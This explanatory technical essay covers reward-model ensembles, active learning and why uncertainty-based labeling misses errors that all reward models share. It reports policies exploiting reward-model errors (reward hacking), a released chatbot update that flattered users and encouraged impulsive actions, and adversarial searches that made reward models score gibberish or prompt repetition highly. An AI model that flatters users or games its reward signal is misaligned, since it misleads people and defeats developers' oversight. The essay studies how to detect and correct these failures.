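Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why an ensemble can miss such errors. They work with the scores of single answers, but the same algebra applies to the difference between two answers. Let d be the true difference in quality. Reward model j estimates it as

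d_j = d + s + e_j.

Here s is the average error of all the models in the ensemble, which is the shared error. What remains for model j is its individual error, e_j. The individual errors sum to zero by definition, so the ensemble's average estimate is d + s. Its disagreement is the average squared distance from that estimate:

average of (d_j − (d + s))² = average of e_j².

Both d and s have dropped out, so disagreement measures only the individual errors, which cancel when the developer averages the scores. It doesn't measure the shared error, which stays in the average.

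Suppose five reward models compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, one answer flatters the user and the other is frank and better. The second pair is two summaries of a contract.

| | Flattering and frank answers | Contract summaries |
|---|---|---|
| True difference, d | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shared error, s | 3.0 | 0 |
| Individual errors | 0.2, −0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.1 | 1.0, −1.0, 0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| The five estimates | 2.2, 1.9, 2.0, 1.8, 2.1 | 1.5, −0.5, 1.0, 0, 0.5 |
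| Average estimate | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Disagreement | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The disagreement within the ensemble is 25 times as large for the contract summaries as for the other pair, although its average estimate for the summaries is exactly right. For the other pair, the ensemble predicts that 88% of people will choose the flattering answer, when only 27% would. A developer who ranks pairs by disagreement would pay for a label on the contract summaries.

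No formula that uses only these scores can detect the shared error. Suppose people really do prefer the flattering answer by 2 points. The shared error is then zero, but the five estimates are still 2.2, 1.9, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, so BALD, Thompson sampling and every other function of the scores must treat the two situations alike. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, identifying the shared error from the scores requires an outside check or an extra assumption about how errors arise.

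A human label can check for errors that the ensemble is confident about. Annotators pick the frank answer 73% of the time when the ensemble is wrong and 12% of the time when it is right. Another reward model is a less reliable check. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that they had kept out of their ensembles. Their scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the apparent size of the ensemble's error depended heavily on which model served as the reference.

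Training on the reward model's mistaken scores can make a rare bad answer common. Under the objective given earlier, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model gives the flattering answer 1% of the time and the frank one otherwise. Training on the ensemble's average scores would raise the flattering answer's share to 36%, while training on the true difference between the answers would cut it to 0.14%.

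Enlarging the ensemble removes only part of the problem. If each model's error is the sum of a common mistake c and an independent mistake u, the variance of the average error across J models is

Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

If the error shared by all models in an ensemble and the error specific to each model both have a variance of 0.5, the error of their average has a variance of 1.0 for one model, 0.6 for five and 0.5005 for a thousand. Gleave and Irving suggested that thousands of members might be enough for useful uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of that size would measure the individual errors very precisely but would not reduce the shared error.

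Real ensembles seem to share large errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three families were only about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because the test measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four.

They also trained a small language model with DPO on prompts chosen either by disagreement or at random. Choosing by disagreement raised the average score from a separate judge by 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, but three training runs are too few to settle whether it helps. The ensemble also supplied the labels, so neither method could have corrected an error that the ensemble's members shared.

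### Mistakes that reward models make together

The classic evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's proposal to pretrain ensemble members separately. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. For each task, they then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models at each size had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data.

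The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of many answers, then scored those picks with the other reward models. Those built from the same pretrained model as the one that made the picks also overrated them, while those with different pretraining scored them significantly lower. This gap remained at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. The members of an ensemble built from one pretrained model will therefore tend to agree on answers that they all overrate.

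Separate pretraining helped but did not solve the problem. In one summarization test, the best of many summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Even with separate pretraining, reinforcement learning found faults that the members had in common:

- For a helpful assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50%.
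- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

These were small models by current standards, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that newer reward models also carry over leanings from the language models they are built on. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

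The researchers then trained Gemma and Llama reward models on identical preference data. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 pairs, which would cost about $41,000 at the earlier generalist price or $3.4 million at the expert price. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The experiment does not show which leaning is the error, but every output head in an ensemble on any one of these models would have the same leaning.

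Reward models built on different base models share some faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model could answer correctly, the models favored the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

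The effect of length varied across the five models. The oldest scored long answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, probably because their developers had tried to remove the older bias. An ensemble of all five would disagree about many long answers, so uncertainty-guided querying could find these length biases. It would have much more trouble finding the bias against hedging, which all five share.

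Shared training data are one likely source of such faults. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges for biases towards features such as length, jargon and vagueness. The models' and judges' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of the tests, and the paper traces the biases to the data used to train popular reward models.

Using models from several companies does not guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies.

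Models that share some errors may not share all of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI judges 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct. The judges' errors were so correlated that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority of the judges was wrong on 280 questions, and the judges were unanimous on 29 of these. On the other 251, at least one judge disagreed with the majority, which gave some warning of the error.

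Checking disputed questions would also have been efficient. The judges disagreed on 681 questions, and their majority was wrong on 37% of them, compared with 9% of the 319 on which they agreed. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors were close calls.

The pattern is similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. In both tests, there was some dissent on roughly nine in ten of the majority's errors. But a single dissenter among 15 produces only a quarter of the variance of an eight-to-seven split, so a question with one correct dissenter may rank too low for a developer to buy a label for it. An ensemble built on one language model will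 usually contain less dissent than 15 separate models.

### How often random choice finds a failure

Uniform sampling ignores confidence, so it can find errors that the whole ensemble shares. Suppose a pool of a million pairs includes 1,000 with the same confident error, and the developer can afford 10,000 labels. Uniform sampling will pick about 10 of the 1,000. Uncertainty-guided querying will pick none if they all rank below the 10,000 most uncertain pairs.

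Whether random selection is good enough depends on how rare the failure is. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n random labels include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance requires about 3/p labels.

| Failure rate | Expected cases in 10,000 labels | Chance of at least one | Labels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Over 99.99% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 3,000 |
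| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

Labeling randomly chosen prompts helps with moderately common blind spots but does little for very rare ones. Getting a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one prompt in 100,000 would cost about $123,000 at 41 cents a label, or $10.2 million at $34. Such a failure can still matter, because a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day.

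The table's figures are also optimistic because they count every label on an affected prompt as showing the failure. If the policy gives the flattering answer only 1% of the time, about 2% of its answer pairs will contain one flattering and one frank answer. Ten affected prompts would then yield 0.2 useful comparisons on average.

Labels can contain evidence of a failure that nobody notices. Suppose the 10,000 random labels include 10 comparisons between flattering and frank answers, and annotators pick the frank one in about 7, contradicting the reward model. If the model makes 2,000 other predictions at 88% confidence and is well calibrated on them, annotators will also contradict about 240 of those. The 7 informative labels look no different from the 240 expected disagreements until someone notices what the 7 have in common.

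### Looking for unfamiliar answers

One reply to the argument is that good selection rules don't rely on disagreement alone. BAL-PM and D-optimal design also use embeddings to favour unfamiliar pairs. This helps because, as Eisenstein and colleagues describe, ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

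These rules avoid the limit that Afrin and Shihab proved because embeddings contain information that the scores do not. But embeddings can only show where labels are scarce, so the developer has to assume that errors are more common there. Many shared errors occur on familiar prompts, since lists, hedges and users with mistaken beliefs are common in chatbot conversations. A developer may already have thousands of labels on similar prompts, so a rule that favors unfamiliar ones would miss these errors.

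The embedding may also fail to separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' tendency to agree with users by deleting the corresponding direction from the models' internal representations. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. If the two kinds of agreement look alike inside the model, they will be hard to tell apart with a rule based on distances between embeddings.

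If nobody has written a prompt that triggers the failure, no diversity term will select it. Finding such prompts takes a deliberate search.

### Improving the uncertainty estimates

Better uncertainty estimates can turn some confident errors into uncertain ones, which a developer would then label. For this to happen, the estimated uncertainty has to rise for wrong answers relative to right ones. Doubling the width of every interval would lower the confident false rate but leave the ranking of pairs by uncertainty unchanged, so the developer would buy the same labels.

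Starting from a Skywork model helped in the *RewardUQ* comparison, but an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen still sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% of the time when Fein and colleagues tested it. That was the lowest rate among the models they tested. Twenty heads on that model could have excellent average calibration even if most of them made this mistake together.

Mixing base models is a more promising way to expose shared errors. If Gemma and Llama reward models score "love" and "freedom" differently, their disagreement reveals a bias that was invisible within either family. The extra computing may be worthwhile when labels cost $34. Mixing doesn't expose faults that all the families share, such as a bias against hedging, and the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this overlap could grow as models become more accurate.

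### Labelling what the policy writes now

Online training addresses this problem best because it makes exploited errors more common in the pool. In the earlier example, training raised the flattering answer from 1% to 36% of the policy's output. The chance that two random answers include one flattering and one frank therefore rises from 2% to 46%. Annotators will then see this comparison often, even if the developer ignores uncertainty when choosing comparisons.

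Disagreement among reward models may also become more useful later in training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's answers as training went on, especially when the reward models had different pretraining. A developer who measures uncertainty only on the starting model's answers would miss this increase in disagreement.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining without selective querying. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a large reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and a new policy. The policies exploited the reward model's errors less from round to round. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones.

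Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth under every design. Some policies failed to recover from early damage when training continued from the previous round's policy. Restarting from the original model each time was more robust but limited how far the policy could improve. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so it is unknown how many rounds a large model would need.

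Online training makes bad answers more frequent, but it doesn't change how often a prompt appears. If a failure affects one prompt in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 prompts still has only about a 10% chance of including it, however strongly the policy has learned the bad answer. The policy may learn that answer from other prompts where the same flaw gets a high score.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of such spreading. OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward signal for that personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The signal applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality was not in use. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's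 answers had risen by 175%. OpenAI began to investigate after users complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher noticed the creatures.

### Harms that annotators do not recognize

The goblins were also hard to catch with preference labels. A single goblin in an answer can be charming, but they appeared too often, and an annotator comparing two answers to one prompt cannot see that. Buying more comparisons would not have helped unless someone had also counted words across many answers.

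Annotators may also prefer the harmful answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

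Standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

Annotators can share the reward model's error. If most of them prefer the flattering answer, their labels confirm the ensemble's prediction, and more labels make the ensemble more confident. Neither choosing queries at random nor choosing them by uncertainty can correct the mistake, because both methods depend on annotators to recognize it.

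## Paying to find confident errors

Ranking pairs by uncertainty puts confident errors at the bottom of the list, so a developer who wants to find them has to spend some of the budget on pairs chosen another way. The simplest way is to choose pairs at random. Developers can also use people, errors they have already found or a second AI system to guess where the reward model is confidently wrong.

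### What a random audit can certify

In a random audit, the developer has annotators check a random sample of pairs and counts the failures. If the failure rate is p, checking about 3/p pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A developer who finds none in n checks can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

If 10,000 checks find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. Those checks cost about $4,100 with generalists or $342,000 with experts. At a 0.03% failure rate, the earlier service with 100 million prompts a day would still produce 30,000 failures a day. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the audit finds one failure and 6.3/n if it finds two.

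The limit applies only to the kind of answers in the sample, so a developer needs a new audit once training changes what the policy writes. It also assumes that annotators recognize every failure they see. If they catch only 60% of failures, the limit after 10,000 checks that find none is 0.05%.

Annotators will sometimes contradict the reward model when it is right, so the developer can collect two more labels for each contradicted pair. If annotators contradict the model on 10% of 10,000 pairs, this adds 2,000 labels and raises the cost of expert labels to about $410,000.

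A uniform audit uses most of its labels on common topics. The developer can instead sort prompts into, say, 100 topics and check 100 pairs in each. A topic that accounts for one prompt in 10,000 then gets 100 labels instead of about one, and if all 100 are clean, its failure rate is probably below 3%. But if another topic accounts for half of all prompts, 100 clean checks there would still allow an overall failure rate of 1.5%, 50 times the limit from the uniform audit.

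### Estimating error from selected labels

A developer who has bought labels on uncertain pairs may want to use them to estimate how often the reward model is wrong. The raw error rate will be too high, because the selection favoured difficult pairs. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 uncertain pairs and 90,000 confident ones, and the developer labels 1,000 of each at random.

| | Uncertain pairs | Confident pairs |
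|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the pool | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Labels bought | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 400 | 20 |
| Pairs that each label represents | 10 | 90 |
| Estimated errors in the pool | 4,000 | 1,800 |

The raw error rate is 420 out of 2,000, or 21%, but the estimate for the whole pool is 5,800 out of 100,000, or 5.8%. In general,

estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum of (error / selection probability),

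where N is the size of the pool, the sum runs over the labelled pairs, and "error" is 1 if the reward model was wrong and 0 otherwise.

The calculation is harder when each choice depends on earlier labels, as it does in active learning. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that make the estimate right on average. A second version adjusts the weights to make the estimate less variable. Both versions take almost no computation.

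If the developer always takes the top-ranked candidates, the confident pairs ranked below them have zero probability of selection, so their errors never appear in the labels and no weighting can correct for them. The developer has to choose with some randomness, so that even the most confident pair has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

The same weights may not improve training. Models usually overfit their training data, which makes their error look too low, while selecting difficult examples makes it look too high. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the two biases partly cancel, so removing only the selection bias may not produce a better model.

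### Paying people to beat the model

Random checks are expensive when failures are rare. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech on the web, where fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, reviewers have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless. At 41 cents a check, finding that page costs $8,200.

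The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each error that trusted reviewers confirmed. The bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its mistake.

The game took several attempts to get right. At first, players waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant verdicts from the classifier, players mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In response, the researchers made each type of error a separate task.

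In the final version, 27% of submissions for the hate-speech classifier exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in an ordinary check spread evenly across confidence levels. For the adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The classifiers were completely confident in about a quarter of the errors that players found, whereas most errors from the ordinary check were near misses.

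On these figures, about one hate-speech submission in 15 exposes a fully confident error. Checking 15 submissions at 41 cents each costs about $6, and the bonuses add at most about $2. The total is far less than $8,200. But players choose what to submit, so the errors they find don't show how common such errors are.

Players could write a good answer and a bad one, and earn a bonus when the reward model confidently prefers the bad one. Other people would have to confirm which answer is better, since the player has a financial interest in the verdict. AI developers use the term "red-teaming" for deliberate searches for harmful failures, whether by people or models.

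Players may need help knowing where to look. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, they see a simple rule that approximates when the model is confident and try to find an exception. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest to find images that leading models misclassify.

### Following up earlier finds

Confident errors often have a common cause, so finding one can show where to look for more. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use this idea to choose which confident predictions a person should check:

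1. The algorithm takes all predictions above a confidence threshold, which was 65% in the experiments, and groups those with similar features and similar confidence.
2. It has a person check one random example from each group. An error earns one point, minus a charge for the cost of the label.
3. It then keeps choosing the group with the highest average score so far plus a bonus, which is larger for groups it has rarely tried.

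In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. It learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The algorithm checked groups of white and brown dogs often and white cats much less. With a budget to check a fifth of the confident predictions, it outperformed methods that chose images at random, chose the least confident predictions, or chose images unlike the training data.

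The method works only if errors cluster and the available features reveal the clusters. It also has little reason to look for a new kind of error while an old one keeps paying. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, show it returning several nearly identical cats. They propose to value a set of discovered errors by

sum over all confident predictions of (confidence × similarity to the nearest discovered error).

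Suppose a flattering answer resembles 300 other answers in the pool, and an answer with an invented citation resembles 100. Once the developer has found one flattering answer, a second adds almost nothing to this sum, while the first answer with an invented citation can add as much as 100.

On four datasets, an algorithm designed for this measure scored 24% to 46% higher than the earlier one. On average, it scored 61% of what a similar algorithm could score if it were given the location of every error. The earlier algorithm did worse on this measure than checking the least confident predictions in the group. The best method therefore depends on whether the developer wants to find many errors or many kinds of error.

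Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, tested the effect of retraining a model on its discovered errors. They first trained their classifier on only three of six kinds of object. In each round, the method compared which images the model treated as similar with which ones people described similarly, then added labels for the 100 images where the two differed most.

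When the researchers added only images of the three missing kinds, accuracy rose from 46% to 83% by the fifth round and then levelled off. About 100 labels per missing kind gave most of the improvement, with little gain after 200. The model also became less confident in its remaining mistakes, so an ordinary uncertainty rule could then find them. To choose 100 images, however, the method needed five written descriptions of each of 1,000 candidates. The researchers took these from an existing dataset, but a developer would have to pay for 5,000 descriptions per round.

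### Searching with another model

A language model can also search for answers that a reward model overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train one to do this by reinforcement learning. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a check. If the target model scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacking model receives a reward of

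target model's score − λ × second model's score,

where λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target rates well and the second model rates very badly.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models and had people judge 50 of the resulting pairs from each. In 79% to 100% of cases, people agreed that the model had scored the worse answer higher. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the second model, but an AI judge confirmed only 24%, so a developer who relied on that judge would have missed most of these failures.

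In a simulated setting, disagreement between two reward models was a good sign of a bad answer only when it was extreme. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70.

To repair the reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary one as better, without asking human raters. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. Adding more made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked, and policies could train two to three times as long before reward hacking began.

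The two rounds increased the computing for RLHF from 224 to 672 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. At an assumed $2 an hour, the extra 448 hours would cost about $900, the price of 2,200 generalist labels or 26 expert ones. Adv-RM still misses answers that both reward models overrate.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do without the second reward model in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. A language model that normally writes good answers proposes likely next words, and the method favours the ones the reward model scores lowest. This should produce a good answer with an undeservedly low score. A language model trained on reversed preferences produces bad answers with high scores in a similar way.

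They apply this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already predicts most confidently and correctly, which an uncertainty rule would rank last. Training on the failures made the reward model more robust to changes such as misspelled or repeated harmful words, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The method assumes that good writers produce good answers even under this pressure. The researchers suggest having people label the results to improve their quality.

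Other searches have found failures that annotators are unlikely to see in an ordinary dataset. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above answers from GPT-5. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that when reward models score each reasoning step, policies could get nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated.

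A limit like 3/n requires a random sample, so a search that finds nothing does not support one. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran searches of up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each step, and found that smaller searches could make a model look more robust than it was. Training against one kind of attack often protected poorly against others. Training against several kinds together worked better and also reduced reward hacking.

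### Asking about what earlier feedback left out

Some confident errors come from the people who gave the feedback. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it passes to someone nearby. The robot can then wrongly infer how much that distance matters, and ordinary active learning wastes its first questions correcting this error.

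Their method sorts the task's features into those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps its beliefs about the first group, discards its beliefs about the neglected features, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. This leaves it uncertain about exactly the neglected features, so a standard information-gain rule selects questions about them.

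After five questions in simulations, the robot's choices scored 13.0% higher on average than with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature to focus on also helped, and it helped more when the robot had discarded its mistaken beliefs. But in simulations with only one neglected feature, these instructions stopped helping after a few questions, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

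The simulated tasks had just eight features, and in the study with people, the researchers told the robot which features the teaching had neglected. No one has a complete list of what matters in a chatbot's answer. Still, a developer who suspects that hurried annotators rewarded a confident tone could ask new annotators to judge factual accuracy alone. Unlike a random audit with the usual instructions, this might expose an error shared by the original annotators and the reward model.

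### Weighting questions by harm

A developer may also care more about some errors than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study whose preferences should receive human labels when an AI model predicts the rest. They rank each question approximately by

estimated error × the person's weight × (quality of that person's labels so far)^(ρ − 1).

The developer sets the weights. If ρ is below 1, the last factor favours people whose preferences the AI predicts badly.

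The estimated error compares the AI's prediction p with the average prediction m of several other models:

m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

If p is 0.5, the estimated error is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. Pair C in the earlier example has a p of 0.97. If the other models predict 0.2, its estimated error is 0.75, so this rule would select that confident error before any pair at 50%. If the other models make the same mistake and also predict 0.97, the estimated error is only 0.03.

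With human labels on 20% of comparisons, this method recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement from replacing all the AI's labels with correct ones, while BAL-PM recovered 50% to 59%. The people and their preferences were synthetic. Doubling the weight of a group containing 10% of the people gave that group more than a third of the labels and lowered average label quality across everyone.

The same formula can weight questions by harm instead of by person. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 40% of uncertain pairs about recipes and 1% of confident pairs about drug doses, and a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a bad recipe. If a bad recipe counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per pair is 0.4 for recipes and 1 for doses. Annotators should therefore label the dose pair first, even though a label on a recipe pair is 40 times as likely to reveal an error.

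Prices can reverse this ranking. If a recipe label costs 41 cents and a dose label costs $34, a wrong dose would have to do more than 3,300 times as much harm as a wrong recipe to justify choosing the dose pair. The developer also needs to estimate the 1% error rate, and can't do so from the reward model's confidence, but could do so by randomly auditing confident predictions about doses.

### Dividing one budget

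Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 expert labels and has to divide them among uncertain pairs, a random audit and answers found by automated search. The following example shows how the best division depends on the cost of missing a failure. Its assumptions are illustrative:

- Labels on uncertain pairs follow the earlier learning curve with a twofold gain, and each percentage point of reward-model error costs the developer $100,000.
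- Audit labels also train the reward model, but only half as well. Labels on search results don't improve its ordinary accuracy.
- There is a 10% chance of a hidden failure that appears in one of every 1,000 random labels. The search can't find it because both reward models share it.
- There is a separate 10% chance of a failure that is too rare for the audit but appears in one of every 200 search results.
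- The developer recognizes a failure the first time it appears. Missing either one costs L.

If u, a and s are the numbers of labels for uncertain pairs, audit and search, the expected cost in dollars is

100,000,000 / √(2u + a) + 0.1L × (exp(−a/1,000) + exp(−s/200)).

Each of the two exponential terms is the approximate chance of missing one of the failures if that failure exists. The table gives the division that minimizes the expected cost.

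| Cost of a missed failure, L | Uncertain pairs | Random audit | Search results | Reward-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 32.1% |
| $100,000 | 9,930 | 0 | 70 | 32.1% |
| $1 million | 7,980 | 1,530 | 490 | 32.6% |
| $10 million | 5,530 | 3,570 | 900 | 33.3% |

If all the labels go to uncertain pairs, the last label is worth about $35. The first label on a search result has a one in 2,000 chance of exposing a failure, so it is worth more than $35 once L exceeds about $71,000. An audit label has only a one in 10,000 chance, but it also provides half the benefit of a label on an uncertain pair, so it becomes worthwhile when L reaches about $180,000.

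With a $10 million budget, the developer spends almost half on finding confident errors. This makes the reward model's ordinary error 1.2 percentage points higher than if the developer had labelled only uncertain pairs, but it reduces the chance of missing a failure, if one exists, to about 3% for the first kind and 1% for the second.

The division also depends on how rare the failure is. If the first failure appeared in one of every 100,000 random labels, the audit would be worth buying only if a miss cost at least about $21 million.
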